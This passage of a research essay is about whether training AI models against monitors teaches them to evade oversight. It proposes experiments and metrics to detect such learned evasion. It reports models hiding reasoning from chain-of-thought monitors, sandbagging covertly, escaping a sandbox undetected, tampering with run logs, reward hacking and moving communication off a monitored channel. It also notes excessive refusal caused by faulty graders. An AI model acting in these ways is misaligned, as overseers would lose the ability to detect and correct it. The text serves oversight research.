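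A chain-of-thought monitor depends on the model having to write its reasoning down. AISI tested how well models solve maths problems without writing any working, with problems rated by how long a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 for the best earlier model. AISI's first estimate for Astra was 30 minutes, and it warned then that the model might have seen some of the problems in training. But *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a broader set of tasks, also put the level at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

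Models have also gained more control over what they write. AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on Astra's release, quotes OpenAI's results on a similar test. Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time in chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These tests measure what models can do when told to. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

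In another test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by the codename DERWENT, did so in 32%.

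The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. OpenAI found that monitors reading only actions worked better on Astra than on earlier models, so this kind of monitoring isn't getting worse in every case.

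Models also often suspect that they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs of such awareness than before and, in some tests, better evasion of reasoning monitors.

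This makes good behaviour in tests harder to interpret. OpenAI planted an illegitimate shortcut in a set of hacking problems. Sol tried to use it most of the time, and Astra never did. But *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of its runs, so the apparent improvement may only mean that it recognised the trap. OpenAI later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

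### What monitors miss and what they still catch

Deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, is unusually hard to monitor because a model that holds back can produce the same output as a model that can't do the task. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, the model could evade even monitors built to detect sandbagging. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model sandbagged covertly. Marcus Williams, who works at OpenAI, adds that Astra sometimes seems to do this, but that is his impression rather than a measurement.

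Tasks that need written reasoning are harder to hide. Astra could solve secret maths problems alongside its assigned work, but a monitor told to look for such problems in its reasoning and actions always detected them.

Recent misconduct outside the tests was also easier to see. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, written for METR, Rein (2026) writes that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers. Agents that hacked other companies left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and activity logs. In one case Rein cites, an OpenAI agent reached an external chatbot, and the company's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes.

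That judgement rests on incidents people noticed, so it can't rule out better-hidden ones. Rein also warns that logs help only if the agent can't tamper with them. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their own run records, although their reasoning still showed what they were doing and METR found no evidence that they had successfully falsified that reasoning.

### Why the cause is hard to identify

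These results are roughly what one would expect if training against overseers had taught models to evade them. But a new model differs from its predecessor in many other ways, and several of those differences could have produced the same results.

General capability may explain much of why models become harder to monitor, and it can have this effect without an overseer penalising anything. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models do more reasoning without writing it down when pretraining makes them better at predicting text, or when their architecture is changed in certain ways. OpenAI calls the ability to reason this way an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but still expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

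Astra's architecture did change to use *recurrent depth*, which means processing the same text several times before writing the next word. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says its computational depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and OpenAI thinks the change had a small effect on monitorability. *Astra is hard to monitor* expresses doubt about this, because monitorability fell more than earlier trends would predict and something has to explain the extra decline.

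Reinforcement learning is another possible cause of the loss of monitorability, but its effect seems to have changed. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that it did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale then tested. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated models' lack of control over their chains of thought as a safeguard. OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak says that Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning. He doesn't believe that direct pressure on the chain of thought caused the loss of monitorability.

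Training on outputs can also put indirect pressure on reasoning, through the spillover described earlier. Pachocki writes that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the line between the outputs they grade and the reasoning they leave alone.

Models may also learn about monitoring by reading about it. Astra's pretraining data may include many accounts of laboratories reading chains of thought, and *Astra is hard to monitor* says OpenAI has neglected this possibility. In an experiment with invented documents, Anwar and colleagues showed that text alone can lead a model to deceive in ways that a monitor often misses.

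The decline was concentrated in destructive actions, sabotage tests and health questions, where a model's reasoning might count against it. When told about a monitor, Astra also shortened its reasoning disproportionately if it was doing something bad. The ability to work without written reasoning doesn't by itself explain this selectivity. A habit learned from overseers would explain it, but so would knowledge picked up from text or obedience to instructions. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* notes that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade.

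Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes something closer to a controlled comparison. In a small run that trained on the chain of thought, the share of reward hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that didn't train on the chain of thought, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

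This is good evidence that direct pressure can make reasoning less revealing at a frontier developer, as it did in smaller experiments. But the run was not part of any production model's training, so it doesn't show how much the same pressure contributed to the decline in released models. It also doesn't test what happens when developers keep retraining the overseer.

### The case for keeping monitors out of training

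A monitor's score is most informative when the policy has never been rewarded for changing it. Zhou and Tao's policies all ended with the same clean monitor score, however much they cheated. Training on a monitor may improve a model's behaviour, but the developer can no longer rely on that monitor to check whether it has.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several laboratories and AISI, warned that the opportunity to monitor reasoning may be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. If that opportunity is lost, it may also be hard to regain, since Anwar and colleagues' recovery method only partly restored the information available to the monitor.

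The strongest argument against keeping monitors out of training is that doing so may not preserve them. If OpenAI is right, Astra's chain of thought became less informative without direct pressure. A developer could then refrain from training on the monitor, leave misconduct uncorrected, and still lose the ability to monitor the model. Defenders of abstention can answer that developers should not speed up a decline that has already begun, and Google's comparison suggests that direct pressure would speed it up.

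### The case for training on some detectors

The alternative is to use some detectors in training and reserve others for checking. The best evidence for this approach is that training against detectors has sometimes worked. Training against lie detectors produced mostly honest policies when the detectors caught nearly all lies, or when a strong KL penalty kept the policy close to a fairly honest reference model. Parekh and Goyal's probe still worked after training because it ran on a frozen copy of the original model. Developers could require conditions like these before using a detector's output in the reward, and stop training on it if its results begin to differ from those of a reserved detector.

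The main objection is that the reserved detector may fail along with the first. Wong and colleagues found that judges not used in training lost nearly as much accuracy as the judge that was. A different kind of detector may be safer, as probes were in *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, but nobody can assume this for a model that has learned to evade in a new way.

Developers also create some selection for policies that evade a reserved monitor just by acting on its verdicts. Suppose that, of every 100 training runs, 60 would produce a policy that misbehaves openly, 30 an honest policy and 10 a policy whose misconduct the monitor can't detect. If the monitor rejects every openly misbehaving policy and the developer retrains until one passes, 25% of accepted policies will be hiding misconduct, up from 10%, but 75% will be honest, up from 30%. Using the same monitor in the reward could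 be much worse, because training could teach the 60 openly misbehaving policies to hide their misconduct.

The two positions differ mainly over how directly a monitor's verdicts should shape the model, and less over whether to use a monitor. A developer gains nothing from a monitor without acting on its alerts, but even repairing the task after each alert puts some selection pressure on the model.

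Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed specialists for AISI in *Loss of Oversight*. Many thought that the second approach, training models to be easier to oversee, could become a central part of safety, but they disagreed about whether the training would generalise. If it doesn't, a model may be transparent only on the kinds of task where developers trained it to be.

### What developers say they do

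OpenAI's position is between the two. In the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI calls the model's underlying alignment the main protection and monitoring an additional layer. Its production monitor reads Astra's inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs together. The company is also investigating monitors that read activations, and training that encourages monitorability without giving models a reason to obfuscate.

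Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that it had accidentally put some pressure on its models' reasoning by letting grading extend to the chain of thought. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes the exposure as "quite a lot". This might explain why Claude models long had more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models. But OpenAI's Astra has caught up, even though OpenAI doesn't blame direct pressure for its loss of monitorability. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still has more control than any current model.

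If architectures that reason less in text work better, a developer that avoids them to protect monitoring will fall behind one that doesn't, and commercial pressure could lead it to adopt them. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, argues that developers should agree on shared bounds for monitorability to avoid such a race. Korbak says OpenAI still believes that a certain level of monitorability is required, but in the statement quoted after Astra's release, he didn't say what that level is.

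## How an experiment could detect learned evasion

None of the experiments described so far varied only how the overseer adapts and then tested whether evasion carried over to new tasks and overseers. Other published studies don't appear to have done so either.

The closest experiment comes from research on propaganda accounts. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, built simulated social-media agents from archived Twitter campaigns. An agent chose the emotion, type and timing of each post, and a detector read the account's history post by post and decided whether to flag the account. They trained one detector only on archived accounts, and others on agents that had learned to evade a detector while it was learning to catch them. Against adaptive agents, the archive-trained detector missed 43% of accounts and the best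 of the others missed 15%, with similar false positive rates.

Training on adaptive opponents evidently made the detector better. The study doesn't show how an adapting detector affected the agents' skill at evasion, because Tian and Rizoiu never took agents trained against a fixed detector and agents trained against an adapting one and compared them on a detector new to both. Every arm of an experiment needs to start from the same policy, because in their study agents with the same reward for evasion improved their survival against a common frozen detector by 17, 25 or 32 percentage points, depending on their earlier training.

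### Four arms and a control

In the missing experiment, researchers would train copies of one policy on the same tasks under four conditions: no overseer, a fixed overseer, a cooperative overseer and an adversarially adapting overseer. They would retrain the last two overseers after every round.

The tasks need a known loophole and an exact check for whether an output used it. They should also vary in difficulty, so that honest work is the better option on only some of them. Every copy of the policy gets the same number of updates, the same KL penalty and, where there is an overseer, the same penalty for a flag. The overseers should also send the same kind of feedback, because if only the cooperative one wrote comments, its policy would learn from more information than the others.

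The arm without an overseer shows how ordinary training affects detection. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) trained models on coding problems that they could pass by hard-coding the test results. As bigsnarfdude (2026) points out in *The Probe Went Silent*, deception probes stopped working even in the runs with no detector penalty. Their AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one, fell from 0.991 to 0.376, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Without those runs, a researcher who saw the same drop in a run with a penalty would probably have blamed the penalty.

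The number of labels is harder to equalise. Suppose each retrained overseer starts with 1,000 labelled outputs and gets another 1,000 after each of five rounds. A fixed overseer with 1,000 labels may do worse because it learned from less data. Giving it all 6,000 at the start equalises the total, but then it starts out stronger than the retrained ones. The experiment probably needs both fixed overseers, one with 1,000 labels and one with 6,000. The two retrained overseers should learn from the same number of outputs, sampled in the same way, so that they differ only in their objectives.

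An overseer that adapts may also become more accurate. A random-error control, like the simulated monitors that Wong and colleagues used, can separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of adaptation. The control makes random errors but has the same detection and false positive rates as the adversarially adapting overseer in each round. If the policies trained against the two overseers end up equally evasive, accuracy alone is enough to explain the result. If only the policy trained against the adapting overseer becomes evasive, it probably learned from the pattern of that overseer's errors.

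The control grader has to draw new errors each time it grades. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tried a grader whose errors had no pattern but never changed, so a wrong answer that passed once would always pass. This grader accepted about 35% of wrong answers. The policy trained against it memorised which answers passed, so after training the grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new questions.

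### Three rates

For each policy and overseer, researchers need the misconduct rate $m$, the detection rate $d$ and the undetected misconduct rate $m(1-d)$.

Measuring $m$ requires ground truth. Huang and colleagues count an attempt by a research agent as a reward hack only if it passes the score threshold and a separate check confirms how it cheated. They count the hack as evasion only if a panel that sees just the submission also clears it.

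The invented policies below show why one rate isn't enough. Training starts with a policy that misbehaves in 40% of its outputs and could end with any of the other three.

| Policy | Misconduct rate | Detection rate, training overseer | Detection rate, held-out overseer | Undetected by training overseer | Undetected by held-out overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 90% | 85% | 4% | 6% |
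| More honest | 2% | 90% | 85% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Evades one overseer | 10% | 20% | 85% | 8% | 1.5% |
| Evades both | 10% | 20% | 25% | 8% | 7.5% |

The overseer catches misconduct in 36% of outputs before training and in about 2% afterwards, whichever of the three policies the model learns. A developer who looks only at the overseer's flags therefore can't tell which policy the model has learned.

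The misconduct rate identifies the honest policy, but it also falls sharply for both evasive policies. The detection rate reveals the evasion, but it doesn't change for the honest policy, whose misconduct fell by 95%. The undetected misconduct rate measures how much misconduct gets through, but not why. A rate of 8% could mean that a policy misbehaves in 10% of its outputs and is caught 20% of the time, or that it misbehaves in 80% and is caught 90% of the time.

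The held-out overseer's 25% catch rate after training is evidence of general evasion only because its rate was 85% before training. If the rate had been 25% from the start, the same result would just show that the overseer was poor.

Overall accuracy can't replace these rates. When Anwar and colleagues tested the model that had learned to conceal product defects, the monitor was right 75.4% of the time but caught only 39.5% of the deceptive answers. Reward is also unreliable. Moya and colleagues show that a verifier can accept a growing share of outputs while hacks make up a growing share of those it accepts.

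The detection rate also has to include misconduct that the overseer never checked. *Monitoring One Channel Is Not Communication Control* (2026) describes agents that could pass information by more than one route while a monitor covered the public one. The monitor kept adapting and stayed accurate on that route, but the agents moved their communication elsewhere. A detection rate calculated only on the public route would have looked excellent because it left out the communication that had moved.

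### Testing the finished policies

Experimenters should freeze some of the held-out overseers before the policy's training begins. Because these overseers can't change, any difference in how they treat the same kind of misconduct must come from the policy's outputs. A useful set would include judges from other model families, an overseer that reads a different channel and, if the budget allows, human reviewers.

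Experimenters should also train new overseers from scratch on labelled outputs from the finished policy, to test whether the evidence of misconduct has disappeared or only changed form. Suppose a new overseer needs 300 labels to catch 90% of the original policy's misconduct. If one trained on the finished policy's outputs also needs about 300, the evidence is still easy to find, and the older overseers were relying on the wrong signs. If it needs 5,000, or never reaches 90%, the misconduct has become harder to recognise.

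Tests on unseen tasks have to distinguish new questions from new kinds of question. Yue and Vance trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", in 814 runs with various graders. A grader's verdicts on single answers had almost no effect on how models answered new questions, but its verdicts on a whole category did have an effect. One grader rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. When asked new questions about former states, the model trained with that grader refused to name 98% of the capitals it had known.

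This was excessive caution rather than evasion, but evasion might spread in the same way. Testing the policy on new problems of a familiar kind would show whether it had memorised particular answers, and testing it on unfamiliar kinds would show how far the habit extends. Style needs a separate test because it doesn't depend on the question. In the same study, training with a grader that rewarded long answers led to longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A policy that has learned a reassuring style might therefore mislead an overseer on many tasks without having learned anything about them.

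Researchers should also save the policy and overseer at regular intervals and test every policy checkpoint against every overseer checkpoint, as OpenAI did with its attackers. Each test should measure the detection rate rather than the reward, because a policy that stops misbehaving also gets fewer penalties. Testing a late policy against overseers from other training runs would show whether it evades overseers in general or only those from its own run.

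### How quickly a policy escapes a new overseer

The most direct test of general evasion skill gives the policy time to adapt to an unfamiliar overseer. A skilled policy might fail at first because it has had no chance to learn that overseer's errors, but still find them much sooner than an untrained policy would. A policy that has learned only one trick may succeed immediately because the new overseer shares a weakness with the one used in training.

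For this test, researchers train the finished policies from every arm, and the original model, against the same new, fixed overseer, with the same tasks and rewards. They then count the training steps until undetected misconduct rises by a set amount. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) uses a suitable criterion. For each loophole, it tracks the share of outputs that exploit the loophole, are wrong and satisfy the judge. Exploitation begins when this share first rises at least 5 percentage points above its initial level and stays there at the next test.

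Suppose the original model takes 300 steps, the policies from the no-overseer and fixed arms take about 280, and the policy from the adversarially adapting arm takes 90. That would be strong evidence that training against an adapting overseer had taught a transferable skill. If the policy from the fixed arm also took 90 steps, training against any overseer would be enough to teach that skill.

Tian and Rizoiu ran the reverse of this test, training a new agent against each frozen detector for 100 rounds. Their best detector still missed only 18% to 23% of accounts at the end. Because they used new agents each time, their test measures how well a detector resists evasion. To measure a policy's skill at evasion, researchers would keep the detector the same and vary the policy's history.

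A model's habits before training can distort the comparison. Lyu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against judges that accepted certain empty or irrelevant answers as correct. They calculated each loophole's *exposure* by multiplying how often the model already produced such an answer by how often the judge accepted it. The model exploited a loophole in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first one it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The number of steps it took to do so was roughly inversely proportional to exposure.

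Suppose a policy writes 256 outputs per step and the new overseer accepts a certain kind of misconduct half the time. A policy that produces this misconduct in 1% of outputs gets about 1.3 rewarded examples per step, and a policy that does so in 4% gets about 5.1. The second policy should escape about four times sooner, even if it is no better at learning new ways to evade oversight.

If researchers measure exposure first, they can predict how soon each policy would escape oversight using only its existing habits. Escaping much sooner than predicted would suggest that a policy is better at finding new tricks. A policy with many old tricks that work on new overseers would also be dangerous, so researchers should report both how quickly each policy escapes and how that compares with the prediction.

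Task difficulty also matters. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, and Wong and colleagues similarly found lower hacking rates on easy ones. A policy that had become better at the tasks might therefore escape more slowly, even if it had also become more skilled at evasion. Choosing problems that all the policies solve about equally often would reduce this effect.

### The divergence test

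Many real tasks have no exact check for misconduct, so Hochberg's *divergence test* compares the training monitor's reports with an independent measure. If misconduct has really fallen, both should show a drop. If only the training monitor shows one, the policy has probably moved toward misconduct that this monitor misses.

Two overseers rarely flag the same share of outputs, so the comparison needs a common scale. If an overseer flags a share $q$ of all outputs, and had detection rate $d_0$ and false positive rate $f_0$ before training, its estimate of the misconduct rate is

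$$\hat m = \frac{q - f_0}{d_0 - f_0}.$$

The figures for the invented policies assume that neither overseer raises false alarms. Both overseers estimate 40% misconduct before training and 2% for the honest policy. For the policy that evades only the training overseer, that overseer estimates 2.2% and the held-out one 10%, so the gap reveals the evasion. For the policy that evades both, the estimates are 2.2% and 2.9%, a gap of only 0.7 percentage points, although the true rate is 10%. This comparison can therefore detect evasion of one overseer without labels from after training, but it may miss general evasion, which would matter most.

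The divergence test also assumes that the held-out overseer's error rates haven't changed. If the policy adopts a new style and the held-out overseer starts to flag honest work more often, a gap will appear without any evasion. A small set of newly labelled outputs would test this assumption. Hochberg reanalysed 266 training runs with the divergence test. A reanalysis can find such gaps, but only runs that varied the overseer's adaptation could show whether the adaptation caused them.

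In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how two graders' scores diverged during training. They trained Qwen3-8B to give medical advice, with GPT-4o-mini scoring its answers against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored its answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2%. Claude's score then fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points.

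A judge with a constant bias would shift its whole curve up or down, so it couldn't make one curve fall while the other rose. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could do this if its errors changed along with the policy. They therefore also examined which criteria GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited and how the policy's answers had changed. Both checks suggested that the policy had learned to apply shortcuts like a template.

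The initial gap of 29 points existed before the policy could exploit anything, so only the increase can result from training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends subtracting the initial gap for this reason. It also recommends reporting both scores, because the same gap can come from very different levels of performance.

### Rescoring with an unseen panel

A single held-out overseer has its own blind spots, so researchers often rescore outputs with a panel of overseers that the policy never trained against. The panel runs only occasionally, so it can use more expensive models. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, Claude cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge, which would have made it too expensive to score every output during training.

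The security evaluation *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), for example, used a fast scorer to guide the search for failures and five judges from different developers to decide which apparent failures were real. At least four of the five had to agree. Across 6,840 attempts, four judges each found harm in 58% to 67%, while the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found it in only 20%. Because Gemini found harm so much less often, a failure usually counted only if the other four judges were unanimous. A different fifth judge could have changed the result considerably, so researchers should publish each judge's verdicts as well as the panel's.

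Experimenters should also choose the panel and its voting rule before training begins, and avoid using its verdicts to pick the best run or decide when to stop training.

Agreement between judges doesn't establish that they are right. *No Free Checker* lists three ways to validate a verifier: measuring how often it agrees with human labels, how well a policy trained on it performs, and how it behaves when something searches for its errors. The third is closest to what a panel of judges faces when it scores a policy that may have learned to evade overseers in general.

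### Results that could look like evasion, or hide it

A policy that misbehaves in 2% of its outputs produces only about 20 cases of misbehavior in a sample of 1,000. If an overseer catches 18 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Collecting 200 cases would take about 10,000 outputs.

The misconduct that remains after training may also differ in kind from the misconduct that training removed. Suppose that before training, 36% of outputs contain misconduct that the overseer always catches and 4% contain misconduct that it never catches. Training then removes everything the overseer catches and changes nothing else. The detection rate falls from 90% to zero, but undetected misconduct stays at 4% of outputs, so the policy conceals no more than it did before. If undetected misconduct had risen to 8%, the policy would have learned to do more of what the overseer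 misses.

Telling every policy to misbehave would provide more cases but would measure something different. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) describes tests of models with and without an instruction to hide the evidence. The tests without the instruction measure how readily a model leaves out evidence, and the tests with it measure how well the model can hide evidence when asked. An experiment on learned evasion needs both kinds of test, because training could increase the tendency or the ability alone.

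That study also sets the monitor's threshold separately for each model, so that the monitor wrongly flags 5% of outputs on a calibration set. This prevents a change in writing style from making one model look easier to catch than another. In the four-arm experiment, researchers should also report detection at the threshold used in training, since the policy learned to get past that one.

#### Degenerate outputs and greater capability

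A policy can also avoid flags by ceasing to do useful work. In one condition of *Monitoring One Channel Is Not Communication Control*, a penalty pushed accuracy below chance because the policy could avoid the penalty by giving deliberately wrong answers. Even when trained with the real answer key, the policy in four of six runs on one of Yue and Vance's datasets ended up outputting "I don't know" for every question.

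An experiment should therefore report the share of tasks that the policy completes acceptably alongside the other rates. Wong and colleagues treated a run as degenerate if it produced less than half as many correct answers as the original model. Blocking a refusal can show whether the policy has lost an ability or only stopped using it. When Yue and Vance prevented their policy from saying "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the former states' capitals that it had been refusing to name.

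Improvement in a policy's capability can look like evasion, because its remaining mistakes fall on harder problems, where any overseer would find them difficult to spot. The arm without an overseer shows how much of the change in detection comes from ordinary learning. Comparing detection only on problems that both policies got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did with their human judges, removes some of the difference in difficulty.

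#### Correlated overseers and faulty labels

If five overseers each missed 20% of misconduct, all five would miss the same case about once in 3,000 times if their errors were independent, but one time in five if they had the same blind spot. Real judges can be much closer to one in five. Yue and Vance compared judges from four laboratories, and when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Policies trained on a majority vote of five judges still learned to refuse at least 85% of the questions about capitals of former states that they could have answered correctly.

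Those errors were wrongful rejections, and judges may share fewer errors about misconduct. Researchers can check this by measuring how often the overseers miss the same cases from the original policy. If the overseers shared few errors on those cases, a later fall in detection across several of them is stronger evidence of a general skill at evasion.

The ground truth can be incomplete too. In the access-control task from *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, leaving one rule out of a verifier changed about 10% of decisions, and an audit without the complete rules couldn't have detected the error. If a faulty check classifies subtle misconduct as honest work, the policy best at evasion will look like the most honest one.

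Comparing the automatic check with human labels helps most when it shows which way the check errs. Lyu and colleagues' check agreed with a person on 195 of 200 answers. In the other five, it marked a correct answer wrong because the policy hadn't put it in the required format. It didn't count any wrong answers as honest.

#### Too few training runs

Thousands of outputs from one training run are only one observation of what the training method does. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) compares a safety guard trained on an evolving archive of threats with one trained on a fixed archive. The guard trained on the evolving archive made fewer errors on familiar kinds of threat in 14 scenarios and more in one. But the comparison includes only one training run for each guard, so its confidence intervals don't cover the variation between runs.

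Chance can easily produce an apparent arms race, in which an attacker seems to adapt and then lose to an improving defender. *Peer Pressure* (2026) reports an attacker whose evasion rate over six periods was 50%, 25%, 75%, 67%, 50% and finally 0%. Each period had only two to four relevant rounds, so an attacker that never changed, with a constant success rate of 45%, could produce the same range. It would fail in all three relevant rounds in the final period 17% of the time.

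Even ten runs per arm may be too few. If six of ten policies became evasive with a fixed overseer and nine of ten with an adapting one, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time if the overseers had the same effect. To detect such a difference, an experiment would need many more runs, or a continuous measure such as the number of steps to escape.

### Which results would support each prediction

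The three predictions about a moving overseer imply different patterns in the adversarially adapting arm.

| Measurement | Honesty becomes the easiest option | The policy cycles through narrow tricks | The policy learns general evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct rate | Falls close to zero while useful work continues | Stays well above zero, often rising after it finds a new trick | Stays well above zero |
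| Detection by held-out overseers | Stays high on what misconduct remains | Rises and falls with the current trick | Falls across overseers with different errors |
| Late policies against saved overseers | Little gets past any of them | Some older overseers catch what newer ones miss | Old and new ones both miss more |
| Fresh overseer trained on the final outputs | Finds little to catch | Learns the current trick from few labels | May need many more labels than before |
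| Steps to escape a new overseer | No fewer than without an overseer | About as many as without an overseer | Clearly fewer, even after allowing for starting habits |

Researchers could attribute a pattern to the overseer's adaptation only if it appeared in this arm and not in the others. If the fixed overseer produced an equally general skill, constant retraining wouldn't be the cause. If the cooperative overseer produced it too, the cause would more likely be retraining than the aim of catching the policy. If the policy in the fixed arm evaded only its own overseer and escaped new ones no faster than before, it would have learned only that overseer's flaws.

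The results could also be mixed. A policy might misbehave in less than 1% of its outputs at the end of training and still escape a new overseer three times as fast as the original model. The hopeful prediction would then be right about the policy's behaviour under the training overseer, and the pessimistic one about what it had learned. The policy would look safe until developers replaced the overseer with a weaker one or trained the policy on a task with a new loophole. Of the measurements in the table, only the speed test would reliably detect such a policy.
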